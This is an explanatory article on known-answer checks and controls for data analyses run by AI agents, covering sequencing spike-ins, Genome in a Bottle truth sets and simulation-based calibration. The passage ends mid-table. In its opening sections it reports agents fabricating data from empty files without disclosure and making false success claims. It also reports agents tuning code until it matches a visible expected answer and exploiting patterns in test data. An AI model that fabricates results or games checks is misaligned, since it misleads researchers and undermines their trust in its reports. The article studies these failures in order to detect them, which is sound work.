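# Known-answer checks and positive controls for AI-run scientific analyses

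## Silent errors in AI-run analyses and the idea of a known-answer check

A known-answer check tests a data analysis by running it on data whose correct result is already known from other means, then comparing the output with that result. Geneticists, astronomers and testing laboratories relied on such checks long before language models existed. The checks now have a new use because scientists hand whole analyses to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that plans steps, writes and runs code, and reports a result. The pipeline is the whole chain from raw data to reported result, including the agent's choices.

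The danger in such a pipeline is the silent error, a wrong result with no crash, warning or other visible sign. Posit, a data-science software company, notes in the outline of a talk about its own agents that in ordinary programming it is often clear whether the code does its job, and a model can write tests and use the results to improve its work. The company adds that it is often much less clear whether the answer from a data analysis is right.

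### From data file to conclusion

Most research agents run on the same loop, which *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reduces to its simplest form. The model reasons about what to do next, acts (usually by running code), reads the result, and repeats these steps until it declares the task finished or gives up.

Suppose a researcher gives such an agent a table of lake measurements, one row per day from 2001 to 2020, and asks whether the surface water has warmed. The agent prints the first few rows, picks a temperature column, joins the table to a list of instrument calibrations, discards unusable rows, fits a straight line and writes that the lake warmed by 0.54 °C per decade. That is a believable number. It could be wrong for any of these reasons:

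- The column called "temp" holds air temperature, and the water temperature sits in another column. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives a clinical version of this slip, in which an agent selects patients by date of visit when the question concerns date of diagnosis.
- The calibration list has no entry for 2003. The join keeps only rows that match in both tables, so 365 days vanish without a message.
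- The instrument recorded Fahrenheit and the agent labelled the slope as Celsius. The true warming is 0.30 °C per decade.
- From 2012 onwards the winter rows are blank. A straight line through the remaining days treats a growing share of summer readings as warming.
- One year's file would not open, and the agent generated plausible temperatures so that the rest of its script could run.

Yang and colleagues provoked the last of these on purpose. They gave seven models data files with no data in them, and all seven generated synthetic data. One file had a nine-column header and no rows. Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave vibration and temperature figures for four machines that did not exist, and drew up a maintenance schedule. When the researchers removed the pressure to finish from the prompt, the models made up data just as often, but undisclosed fabrication fell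 from 20.6% to 3.2% of runs.

Those scenarios gave agents no honest way to complete the task, so they are weak evidence of how often agents invent data in daily use. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which followed agents through 100 real research tasks, found that invented results were rare, but its worked example is serious. An agent that could not read the tables in its source papers filled in group averages from assumptions, then reported pooled effect sizes with confidence intervals. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes the same behavior in Earth-science agents, whose developers banned it and now require any tool that cannot reach its real source to return an explicit failure that names what is missing.

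### Known answers, consistency and controls

To check the lake pipeline, the researcher can write a second table with the same columns and quirks, in which the water warms by exactly 0.30 °C per decade, and give the agent the same request. An answer of 0.54 would reveal the unit error. This is a positive control, a case where the effect is present and the pipeline must find it. The researcher can also use a table with no trend as a negative control, to check that the pipeline doesn't find one.

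A consistency check tests whether the output satisfies a rule that every correct output must satisfy, so it doesn't require knowing the answer in advance. For example, the years 2001 to 2020 contain 7,305 days, so the rows the agent used and the rows it reports discarding must add up to 7,305. This check would catch the faulty join but miss the Fahrenheit slip, which doesn't change the number of rows.

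A rapid COVID-19 test has both kinds of control built in. The Virginia Department of Health's *BinaxNOW™ COVID-19 Ag Card Quality Control Procedure* (2020) describes them for one brand. A pink or purple control line confirms that the sample has flowed along the strip and that the reagents work, and the clearing of the background colour in the result window serves as a negative control. According to the instructions for the same card on the website of the FDA, the US drug regulator, a control line on its own means that the detection worked and found no viral protein. Without that line, a blank window could also mean that the strip had failed.

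The control line does not show that the user collected an adequate sample, as OraSure Technologies states in the instructions for its own brand of test. Someone who never swabs their nose can get a control line and a false negative. Similarly, the invented lake table can show that the pipeline finds warming in a sound table, but not that the real table came from the right lake.

Researchers need both positive and negative controls, because a pipeline that always answers "yes" passes every positive control. *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) shows how misleading one control alone can be. Liu simulated monthly investment returns, some with a weak predictor hidden among eight candidates and some with none, and asked agents whether they could forecast better than the historical average. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 74% of the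 samples with the strongest signal. It also claimed success in 34% of the samples with no signal, while a conventional regression test did so in 8%.

Liu then added a sentence to the instructions requiring significance at the 5% level. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of false claims fell from 20% to zero, but its success rate in finding the real signal also fell, from 59% to 6%. A researcher who ran only the negative control would have seen no problem with the pipeline.

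### Testing the code and testing the pipeline

Programmers already test code against known answers. *Software testing*, a chapter of Russell Poldrack's online book on scientific programming, gives the example of a function that computes a planet's escape velocity. The test supplies the mass and radius of the Earth and passes if the function returns about 11,186 metres per second. This is a unit test, which covers one component, whereas an integration test runs the whole application.

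The same chapter shows why the answer must come from outside the pipeline. GPT-4 wrote a test of this function for Jupiter, and the test failed even though the code was correct, because the model had paired Jupiter's average radius with the expected velocity for its larger equatorial radius.

Even a sound integration test of the agent's finished script doesn't test the agent itself. The script may correctly compute a slope from the air-temperature column when the agent should have chosen a different column. To test the whole pipeline, the researcher has to give the agent the raw known-answer file, with the same wording and tools as in the real task, and judge the conclusion it writes.

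Tests of individual components can miss silent failures. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) describes a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. The tests and checks kept passing during most incidents, and people looking at the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. The longest-lasting failures were in the connections between components, where no test ran. This was one system doing household work for Wu, its developer, so the 70% figure should not be applied to science, but scientific pipelines have the same kind of connections between components.

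### How common silent errors are

Counting silent errors requires an answer key because nothing in the run reveals them. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used the keys of three public benchmarks, with 1,054 data-analysis tasks in total, to test DS-STAR, an agent that already verifies its own plans repeatedly. The paper then examined the 580 runs that scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), DS-STAR had delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure. Each such run was counted once, under its main error. The audit excluded runs that earned partial credit, so the true number of flawed results may well be higher.

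One task required two top-five rankings side by side. An agent merged them without specifying how to match the rows, so the software paired every row in one ranking with every row in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows instead of five. In another case, a join dropped a whole year of data, much as in the lake example.

Yan and colleagues built a second agent, RADAR, which uses a program to check each operation against the data. If the agent filters for "United States" but a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada", the program rejects the filter and returns the list. It also rejects the merge if there is no pairing rule. These consistency checks don't use the answer key. When both agents used the same language model, silent errors fell from 405 to 289 with RADAR, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24.

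The checks explain only part of the reduction in silent errors, because RADAR also reads its source files more carefully. With the checks, feedback and repairs switched off, RADAR made 377 silent errors, 88 more than with them on.

The remaining 289 matter more. They make up 28% of the results RADAR delivered, so a user without an answer key would have had a more than one-in-four chance of receiving a wrong result. More than half involve scope or selection, meaning that the agent analysed the wrong part of the data. These errors fell only from 17.6% to 15.6% of delivered results, while errors in transforming data fell from 12.4% to 3.7%. This is because the checks look for conflicts between an operation and the data, and filtering for the wrong country creates no conflict if the name is spelled correctly. A known-answer check can catch such a mistake because it compares the conclusion with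 the correct answer.

The audit used a low-cost model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and other models may produce a different count. But on one of the benchmarks, switching to GPT-5.6 Luna raised RADAR's score only from 0.723 to 0.738.

*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) shows the errors in more detail. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through an analysis of Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. The researchers ran each of three stages 219 times and compared the output with a reference solution. The agent succeeded in 58% of trials at data preparation, 88% at separating signal from background, and 74% at sorting events into categories. The failures divide as follows.

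| Failure | Data preparation | Signal separation | Categorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data weights zero | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Dummy data created | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Incorrect branch name | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic error | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Function-calling error | 1 | 3 | 26 |
| Intermediate file not found | 17 | 13 | 6 |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 93 | 25 | 57 |

A weight sets how much an event counts in the analysis, so a sample whose weights are all zero has no effect, even though the file has the right shape. A branch is the physicists' term for a column. Dummy data are placeholders like the invented lake temperatures, and a semantic error is code that runs but does the wrong thing. Zero weights, dummy data and semantic errors make up 92 of the 175 failures, and all three can occur without stopping a program. The researchers could count them because they had a reference solution for every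 stage. An output had to match the reference exactly, so a defensible alternative would also have counted as a failure.

### Why one pass is not enough

Unlike a fixed program, an agent may write different code each time it runs, so passing a known-answer check once does not guarantee that it will pass again. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues found that outputs varied even when they set the temperature, which controls a model's randomness, to zero.

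Results can vary widely between identical runs. *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents 16 microscopy tasks, three times each, and scored the results from 0 to 1. In 40% of agent-task pairs, the score differed by more than 0.2 between runs. Neither a run's duration nor the judged quality of its method was a usable guide to whether its result was right. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, two agents retried problems they had solved once and succeeded in only 49 of 70 attempts. Some variation is legitimate, since analysts can defend different methods. But *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that independent runs on the same data often reached opposite conclusions about the hypothesis, which a single run would not show.

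The number of times a check should be repeated depends on the error rate it needs to detect. If an agent errs with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, then *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that errs 30% of the time passes a single check 70% of the time, but passes ten in a row less than 3% of the time. If all *n* runs pass, we can rule out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 95% after one pass, 26% after ten and about 5% after 59.

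It takes less work to save the script that passed the check and run it on the real data. The check then covers the code, but not the choices the agent must still make for the real data, such as which column holds the water temperature.

An agent may also recognize the test and give the published answer from its training data without computing it (memorization). Liu therefore removed the predictors' names, rescaled the predictors and reversed the sign of some. Pan and colleagues forbade their agents from looking up the study behind each task.

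Agents also revise their code until it works, which can defeat a check. An agent that can see the expected slope of 0.30 can keep trying methods until one gives 0.30. Models can also exploit patterns in the test data even when the answer is hidden. In one of Liu's experiments, the simulated returns drew on a limited pool of past values, and some of the submitted models predicted the next return by matching repeated sequences in the data, so Liu took the main error rates from a different set of simulations. The agents never had access to the final 360 months of data, and a separate program did the scoring.

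A researcher who keeps the answer hidden and repeats the check still needs to find out how many errors each kind of check catches, and what to do when nobody knows the right answer, a situation software testers call the oracle problem.

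## Spike-ins and reference samples in sequencing

A sequencing machine turns the DNA or RNA in a sample into millions of strings of letters, called reads. Software then works out which gene or stretch of the genome each read came from. Nobody knows the right answer in advance for a patient's tumour or a spoonful of soil, so geneticists supply known answers in two ways. They can add a spike-in, material of known identity and amount, to the sample before measuring it, or they can sequence a reference sample, such as the DNA of one person whose genome many laboratories have already studied in detail.

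A spike-in passes through the same tubes, machine and software as the sample it is added to, so it can reveal a fault in that run. A reference sample needs its own run, but it tests the pipeline on a whole human genome instead of a few dozen artificial molecules.

### The ERCC standards

Cells copy their active genes into RNA, and researchers count the copies (transcripts) to learn how active each gene is. The External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) developed the first widely accepted spike-ins for this work. *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling* describes the set as 92 artificial transcripts in four groups of 23. Two ready-made mixtures contain all 92 in different proportions. The ratio of Mix 1 to Mix 2 is 4:1 for one group, 1:1 for another, and 1:1.5 and 1:2 for the other two. Concentrations range from 0.01 to 30,000 attomoles per microlitre (an attomole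 is about 600,000 molecules), according to *The impact of amplification on differential expression analyses by RNA-seq*.

If the pipeline works, ten times as much of a transcript should give ten times as many reads. To test this, the researcher plots log read count against log known concentration and fits a straight line. The table gives invented counts for six transcripts, each 1,100 letters long.

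| Concentration (attomoles per microlitre) | Reads, correct pipeline | Reads, faulty pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 290 | 252 |
| 1,000 | 3,100 | 956 |
| 10,000 | 29,000 | 1,001 |

For the correct pipeline, the fitted line is log₁₀(reads) = 0.48 + 1.00 × log₁₀(concentration). The slope of 1 means read counts are proportional to concentration. The intercept means a concentration of 1 gives about three reads (10^0.48 ≈ 3).

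Zero has no logarithm, so the transcript with no reads stays out of the fit, but it matters for the detection limit. A transcript at a concentration of 1 yields three reads on average, and chance leaves it with none in about 5% of runs (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). This pipeline would detect it in the other 95%, but would detect a transcript at a concentration of 0.1 in only 26% of runs.

The faulty pipeline discards reads that start at the same position. An agent could easily make this mistake because analysts often do the same in DNA work, where such reads are usually laboratory copies of a single molecule. But a 100-letter read has only 1,001 possible starting positions on a 1,100-letter transcript, so an abundant transcript produces many genuine reads with the same start, and the agent discards nearly all of them. The slope falls to about 0.65. In the real genes, the same step would shrink large differences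 in activity without any warning.

Researchers sometimes reduce the comparison to R², which measures how closely the points follow a line. *Identification of key factors conquering developmental arrest of somatic cell cloned embryos* reports an R² above 0.95 for almost all its samples as a sign of accurate detection. A high R² alone doesn't establish accuracy. If a pipeline took the square root of every count, the points on the logarithmic plot would follow a line just as closely, but the slope would be 0.5.

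### Errors that the two mixes reveal

A researcher who adds Mix 1 to one set of samples and Mix 2 to the other knows what ratio the pipeline should report for every spike-in. If the pipeline reports 3.2 where the true ratio is 4, the ratio error is log₂(3.2/4), or −0.32. The pattern of errors across the four groups of transcripts helps identify the cause.

| True ratio, Mix 1 to Mix 2 | Read totals not corrected | Sample labels swapped |
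|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

In the middle column, the samples with Mix 2 received twice as many reads as the others, and the pipeline didn't correct for this (a step called normalization), so all four ratios are half what they should be. In the last column, the agent has confused the two groups of samples, so every ratio is inverted. The 1:1 transcripts can't be used to detect the swap, but they are useful as negative controls.

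The Sequencing Quality Control project, a large comparison of laboratories and methods, used this design. According to *Comprehensive evaluation of differential gene expression analysis methods for RNA-seq data*, the project's first group of samples contained RNA from ten human cell lines with Mix 1, and its second contained human brain RNA with Mix 2. If both groups had received the same mix, every spike-in ratio would have been 1:1 with or without a swap, so the spike-ins could not have revealed a swap.

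Even with two mixes, the check misses a swap between samples in the same group, or a mislabelled tube that received the mix matching its wrong label. The record of which tube received which mix must come from the laboratory's notes. If the agent infers it from the sample sheet, the check will miss mistakes in the sheet.

Spike-ins can also reveal lost reads. If the pipeline skips one of two equal-sized data files, a concentration of 1 yields 1.5 reads instead of 3, so the detection limit doubles. The slope of log reads against log concentration stays at 1, so the researcher also needs to check the intercept.

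ERCC spike-ins don't reveal whether the gene annotation, the file that lists where each gene lies in the genome, is wrong. The pipeline matches spike-ins to their own reference sequences, so it can count all 92 correctly while assigning human reads to the wrong genes. Because laboratories add ERCC transcripts after extracting the RNA, the spike-ins also don't measure RNA lost during extraction.

### The dispute over normalization

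Using spike-ins to correct the data is more controversial than using them to check it. Most normalization methods assume that the activity of most genes stays the same. If a treatment doubles the activity of nearly every gene, these methods can scale the doubling away. Spike-ins can avoid this problem because biology doesn't affect how much of them the laboratory adds, as *Normalization Methods for the Analysis of Unbalanced Transcriptome Data* argues.

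*Normalization of RNA-seq data using factor analysis of control genes or samples* (Risso et al., 2014) concluded that ERCC spike-ins were not reliable enough for standard rescaling. Later single-cell work supports this concern: *Batch effects and the effective design of single-cell gene expression studies* found that ERCC counts differed among the three people whose cells it compared. Rescaling by such counts could distort the differences that the researchers wanted to measure. *A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* points out that the method also depends on the laboratory process capturing spike-ins and natural RNA equally well.

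Supporters have replied with data from other experiments. *cdev* examined data from five species and found that counts of different ERCC transcripts rise and fall together. It argues that such fluctuations are normal in unnormalized counts. This addresses the complaint that raw counts vary, but not the finding that they vary with the person.

*Assessment of Single Cell RNA-Seq Normalization Methods* compared seven methods on 120 sequencing runs. Methods that used the spike-ins were significantly better at grouping cells correctly. One of these methods, RUVg, came from Risso and colleagues themselves. It uses the spike-ins to estimate technical variation across all the samples, rather than simply dividing each sample by its spike-in total. So the evidence is more against simple rescaling than against spike-ins.

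The dispute also affects how to use spike-ins as a check. A small ratio error may come from the laboratory rather than the code, so researchers need repeat measurements to learn how much variation is normal. Once a pipeline has used a spike-in to rescale the data, that spike-in can no longer independently test the rescaling. A researcher could rescale with half of the 1:1 transcripts and keep the others for the check.

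### Sequins and known changes in splicing

A human gene usually produces several versions of its transcript, called isoforms, because the cell can splice the transcript's segments together in different ways. Sequins (short for "sequencing spike-ins") reproduce this, unlike the ERCC transcripts. The RNA set has 160 isoforms from 76 artificial genes, at concentrations spanning four orders of magnitude, according to *Accurate expression quantification from nanopore direct RNA sequencing with NanoCount*.

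Sequins also come in two mixes. *The long and the short of it* used them to test analysis methods for long reads. In that study, 21 genes were more abundant in Mix B than in Mix A, 23 were less abundant, and the 32 unchanged genes were negative controls. In 28 genes, the proportions of the isoforms differed between the mixes. Suppose a gene has 30 copies of one isoform and 10 of another in Mix A, and the reverse in Mix B. A pipeline that counts whole genes will correctly report 40 copies in both mixes, but a pipeline meant to measure splicing must detect the change in isoform proportions.

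Other sequins test for variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from the standard reference genome. Their designers take a stretch of human DNA that contains a variant and reverse the order of its letters, so that GATTACA becomes ACATTAG. The reversed sequence has the same proportions of letters and the same repeats as the original, which makes it similarly hard to sequence. But it doesn't match the human genome, so software can separate it from the patient's DNA. This lets a laboratory add a rare mutation to every patient's sample without mistaking it for one of the patient's own. Software can also write variants into real reads after sequencing, but this doesn't test the laboratory steps.

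### How Genome in a Bottle builds a truth set

A reference sample needs an answer key, which geneticists call a truth set. The best-known truth sets for human DNA come from the Genome in a Bottle consortium, hosted by NIST, the US standards institute. NIST lists seven characterized genomes: a pilot genome, HG001, and those of two families of mother, father and son, one Ashkenazi Jewish and one Han Chinese. Researchers use the Ashkenazi son's genome, HG002, especially widely.

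The consortium sequences the same DNA with several technologies because they tend to make errors in different places. Short reads contain few wrong letters, but a short read that matches two nearly identical parts of the genome could belong to either. Long reads can span such repeats, but they are more likely to have extra or missing letters, especially in runs of a single letter. Software searches each data set for variants. The consortium then combines the results, using each technology's known weaknesses to settle disagreements, and leaves out regions where it can't settle them.

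The finished truth set consists of a list of variants and a map of confident regions. Inside a confident region, the person's DNA matches the reference genome wherever the list has no variant. Without the map, nobody could tell a pipeline's false discovery from a real variant the consortium had missed.

Reference samples from a family also allow a consistency check, because a child inherits almost every variant from a parent. For the Ashkenazi family, DNAnexus' *Genome in a Bottle (GIAB)*, a guide to the files on a commercial data platform, lists a stricter map that leaves out regions where the variants don't fit this pattern.

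Before a release, the consortium also has outsiders test its work. *Q100 Variant Benchmarkset External Evaluation* (Olson, 2024) asked for volunteers from laboratories that had their own accurate results for HG002. The consortium would compare those results with its draft truth set, and each volunteer would inspect 50 to 100 of the disagreements over small variants by hand. The aim was to find errors in the truth set, not to rank the laboratories.

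### Precision and recall

Suppose the truth set lists 4,000 variants in some confident regions, and a pipeline reports 3,990 there, of which 3,960 match the list. The pipeline has made 30 false discoveries and missed 40 real variants. Precision, the share of reported variants that are real, is 3,960/3,990, or 99.2%. Recall, the share of real variants that the pipeline found, is 3,960/4,000, or 99.0%. Geneticists often combine the two in their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which here is 2 × 3,960/(3,990 + 4,000), or 99.1%.

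The percentage of positions called correctly would be useless for judging a variant-calling pipeline. A person's DNA matches the reference genome at more than 99.8% of positions, so a pipeline that found no variants would still be more than 99.8% accurate.

Matching the two lists takes care because the same variant can be written in several ways. If the reference reads CAAAT and the person has CAAT, a pipeline may record the loss of the first, second or third A. The standard tool hap.py recognizes these as the same change. *Ensilication preserves high-molecular weight native DNA for clinical long-read sequencing* used it to label every call as a true positive, false positive or false negative. An agent that wrote its own comparison and matched variants by position could count one correct call as both a false positive and a false negative.

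The scores can reveal faults in steps that analysts take for granted. *CBIcall* tested a variant-finding pipeline on the Ashkenazi family. For single-letter variants, the F1 score was about 99.1% for all calls, but only 94.9% for the calls that the pipeline's quality filter had marked "PASS". Removing false calls raises F1, so the filter must have discarded many real variants. If the remaining calls were nearly all correct, it discarded roughly one real variant in ten. An agent that kept only "PASS" calls, as is common practice, would have delivered the less accurate set of calls.

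### The precisionFDA challenges

The FDA's precisionFDA platform has twice used these genomes in a public contest. In 2016, contestants analysed HG002 before its truth set was public. For the second contest, in 2020, 20 teams submitted 64 sets of variants for HG002 and his parents. The organizers scored them on the parents, for whom only an older truth set, limited to easier regions, was available at the time. Olson, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2*, report these winning F1 scores:

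| Data | All confident regions | Difficult-to-map regions |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina (short reads) | 0.997 | 0.969 |
| PacBio HiFi (long reads) | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Oxford Nanopore (long reads) | 0.965 | 0.983 |
| Several technologies combined | 0.999 | 0.994 |

The winning short-read score is 0.997 overall but 0.969 in the difficult regions, where its shortfall from 1 is about ten times as large. A laboratory interested in a gene in one of those regions would learn little from the overall score.

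Nanopore's higher score in the difficult regions comes from the truth set, because the difficult-region test leaves out single-letter runs longer than ten letters, where nanopore reads are weak. The choice of regions also raised the scores of the 2016 contest winners. When Olson's team rescored the winners' original submissions against the newer truth set, which covers harder regions, the scores fell substantially.

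### Errors and gaps in the truth set

The 2020 version of the truth set raised coverage of the reference genome from 85% to 92%. It still left out very similar duplicated segments, the centromeres, many medium-sized insertions and deletions, and larger rearrangements, according to Bio-IT World's *Truth Challenge v2* (2020). A pipeline's errors in these excluded regions don't lower its score.

The newest truth set avoids much of this problem by starting from an assembly of HG002's own genome. An assembly reconstructs a genome by joining overlapping reads, without using another person's genome as a guide. In *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) assembled both sets of HG002's chromosomes, one from each parent. They used long reads to build the sequence and short reads from the parents to tell the two sets apart. Volunteers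 inspected a sample from each category of proposed corrections, and the team applied the category if they confirmed more than half of its sample. The team made 38,037 small corrections over three rounds and detected no errors in 99.4% of the corrected assembly.

The assembly adds 701 million letters missing from the previous truth set, as well as both sex chromosomes. One added region, on HG002's maternal copy of chromosome 16, contains an extra copy of *DUSP22*, a gene family associated with several cancers. No earlier truth set for HG002 could have tested whether a pipeline found this extra copy.

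Hansen and colleagues also used the assembly to look for errors in the old truth set. In the regions that both covered reliably, outside duplicated segments, the two differed on 219 variants. Nearly all turned out to be errors in the old truth set. In a random sample of 20, the researchers found two errors and one doubtful case in the assembly. An agent scored against the old truth set could therefore lose points for correct answers, though 219 is a small fraction of the millions of variants in a genome.

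The gaps in a reference variant list matter more than its errors. The team checked an older HG002 assembly against the new one and found 66,544 errors. Only 30,505 lay in the variant list's confident regions, even though the list was an updated version made from the new assembly. The conventional method would not have examined the other 54%.

The new assembly is still unfinished in the long repeated stretches that carry the genes for the cell's protein-making machinery, and the team excludes these and other doubtful regions from scoring. The DNA also comes from cells grown in the laboratory, which acquire mutations as they divide. Earlier work found 85 single-letter variants that were present in only 5% to 30% of the reference DNA. A very sensitive pipeline could correctly report one of these and have it scored as a false positive. *Characterization of subclonal variants in HG002 Genome in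 a Bottle reference material* (Cleveland, McDaniel and colleagues, 2025) catalogues such variants so that laboratories can score them separately.

Anyone who runs this check needs to specify the version of the variant list. DNAnexus marks the 2020-era list for HG002 as deprecated and names a draft based on the new assembly as its successor. An agent told only to "use Genome in a Bottle" may choose the older list because it appears in many published methods.

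### Mock microbial communities

A mock community is a reference sample for sequencing mixtures of microbes, such as those in soil, gut and water samples. A laboratory combines known microbes in known proportions, sequences the mixture, and compares the pipeline's estimates with the known composition. Any microbe in the results that the laboratory did not add is a false positive, whether it came from contamination or a software error.

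Mock communities have exposed biases that can make a plausible result badly wrong. Bacteria with thick cell walls are harder to break open, so some extraction methods undercount them. Another bias arises because species carry different numbers of copies of 16S, the gene many surveys use to identify bacteria. *Escherichia coli* has seven copies and the tuberculosis bacterium has one, so *E. coli* would produce 87.5% of the 16S reads from an equal mixture of their cells even if every laboratory step worked perfectly. A mock community will reveal the error if an agent treats shares of reads as shares of cells.

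A mixture of whole cells tests DNA extraction and the steps after it, whereas a mixture of purified DNA tests only the later steps. A laboratory can sequence both to tell whether a bias arises during extraction. Both mixtures contain only a few well-known species, so they are much simpler than soil, where many microbes have no reference genome for the software to match.

Sequins can bring a known answer into the soil sample itself. *Synthetic microbe communities provide internal reference standards for metagenome sequencing and analysis* describes a set of sequins that represent artificial microbial genomes, which researchers add to the DNA from an environmental sample. The developers tested the set against mock communities before using it on real samples. Because sequins are added as DNA, they can't reveal whether extraction failed to break open microbes with thick cell walls.

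### AI agents and a public answer key

The obvious way to test an AI agent on these materials is to give it the raw reads from a Genome in a Bottle sample, a mock community or an experiment with both ERCC mixes, and score its conclusions against the known answer. There appear to be no published examples from 2025 or 2026, and the closest work tests something else.

*BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses six agents to choose the settings for a DNA pipeline, interpret its quality reports and decide what needs human review, while established programs do the sequence analysis. In its evaluation, the agents' settings agreed with expert practice. This is weaker evidence than agreement with a truth set, because standard practice can be wrong for a particular pipeline, as the "PASS" filter in *CBIcall* was. *BaseCamp* records what each filter removes, which would help a person notice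 if a filter removed too much.

*AVA* (2026) tests a later step, in which an agent reviews doubtful variants in cancer samples by examining the individual reads, much as a specialist would. A small model that a hospital could run on its own computers matched much larger ones on several measures. But the agent's reasoning about some variants was biased, and the developers had not yet tested whether different instructions would change its answers.

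Many variant-finding programs use machine learning, and because the answers for HG002 are public, developers can train these programs on the same genome that others use to test them. Olson, Wagner and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 2020 contest by dividing each program's error rate on HG002's parents by its error rate on HG002, whose truth set was already public. A ratio above 1 means that the program did worse on the parents. The median ratio was 1.06 for short-read entries, but one reached 4.38. The ratios were generally higher for machine-learning programs that used PacBio reads or several technologies, including the best performers.

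This doesn't prove that the programs had overfitted to HG002, since the data and truth sets also differed between family members. The nanopore entries had ratios below 1, perhaps because the parents' samples had nearly twice as many reads per position. But the parents share many variants with their son, so the comparison may understate any overfitting.

A similar pattern appeared when researchers retrained Google's DeepVariant on the Platinum Pedigree, a newer truth set (Diagnostics World, 2025). Its errors on single-letter variants fell by about 38% on the Platinum Pedigree but by only 18% on Genome in a Bottle. Some of that gap may reflect the harder regions in the newer set, but a laboratory that looked only at the first figure would probably expect too much of the retrained program.

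An agent is unlikely to recite millions of variants from memory, but it may recognize the sample from a file name and download the truth set. It may also remember which settings score well on HG002 and use them on a patient's sample, where they may not suit the data. Removing the names and blocking internet access would prevent the download, but the agent could still use a program trained on HG002. To avoid testing a program on its own training data, the researcher needs a genome that its developers did not use, or at least chromosomes that they left out of training. The safest choice is a well-characterized sample whose truth set has never been public. Clinical proficiency tests use such samples to keep the answers from the laboratories they assess.

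## Simulated data with known parameters

A researcher who fits a statistical model can create a known answer by simulating data. The model has parameters, which are the unknown numbers that the analysis should estimate, such as a lake's rate of warming. In a parameter recovery test, the researcher chooses true values for the parameters, simulates data from them, runs the pipeline on the simulated data, and compares the estimates with the true values.

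### A regression with a known slope

A simplified lake table has one average temperature per year from 2001 to 2020, with every fourth year missing. The researcher simulates many such tables in which the lake warms by 0.30 °C per decade and each year's temperature varies around that trend with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C. The pipeline must report the slope and a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95% of such ranges contain the true value. The table below shows how three pipelines would perform over a large number of simulations.

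| Pipeline | Average slope | Average interval | Intervals that contain 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | ±0.19 | 95% |
| Fills missing years with the mean | 0.22 | ±0.15 | 82% |
| Counts every row four times | 0.30 | ±0.08 | 64% |

Filling the gaps with the mean temperature flattens the trend, so the estimated slope is biased. The last pipeline joins the temperatures to a calibration list with four entries per year, which turns 15 rows into 60. Its slope is right on average, but the software treats the copies as independent observations and reports an interval less than half as wide as it should be. This mistake shows up only in the coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value.

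One successful recovery is weak evidence that a pipeline is correct. Both faulty pipelines would pass a single test more often than not, and the correct one would fail 5% of the time. Over 100 simulations, the correct pipeline's coverage would usually be between 90% and 99%, and the faulty pipelines' coverage would usually be below 90%.

Some mistakes make recovery more likely, so coverage of 100% is also a warning sign. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) describe code that sets two variances to 10 instead of 1. This makes the intervals about three times too wide, so they nearly always contain the true value.

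### Simulation-based calibration

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone sees the data. It combines the prior with the data to produce a posterior, the updated distribution. Software usually represents the posterior as a list of samples, with more samples where the probability is higher.

A correct Bayesian pipeline can fail a recovery test that uses one fixed true value. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that Bayesian intervals generally have the stated coverage only on average over the prior. A pipeline whose prior favours slopes near zero could therefore have poor coverage when the true slope is 0.30, even if it is correct. Drawing a new true value from the prior for each simulation solves this problem.

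Cook, Gelman and Rubin built a test on this idea in 2006. They calculated the fraction of each posterior that lay below the true value, and checked whether these fractions were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test can raise false alarms when the software represents the posterior by a limited number of samples. Talts and colleagues found that it indicated serious problems in a linear regression that Stan, a widely used Bayesian program, fits accurately. Their own procedure, simulation-based calibration (SBC), avoids this by counting samples:

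1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from that value.
3. Run the pipeline on the data set to obtain *L* posterior samples.
4. Count how many samples are smaller than the true value. This count is the true value's rank, a whole number from 0 to *L*.
5. Repeat these steps *N* times and plot the ranks in a histogram.

If the pipeline is correct, the true value and the samples come from the same distribution for any given data set. The true value is therefore equally likely to take any of the *L* + 1 positions among the *L* ordered samples, so the histogram of these positions should be flat.

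With 99 samples there are 100 possible ranks, which fit into 20 bins of five. If the pipeline is correct, the expected count in each bin after 1,000 simulations is 50, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 6.9. The 99% band for each count runs from about 32 to 68. Even with a correct pipeline, there is roughly an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 counts falls outside the band, so a single count of 70 is weak evidence of a fault.

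A pattern across the bins is stronger evidence, and its shape helps identify the fault. The next table gives approximate counts, assuming the posteriors follow a bell curve.

| Computed posterior | First bin | Each middle bin | Last bin | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
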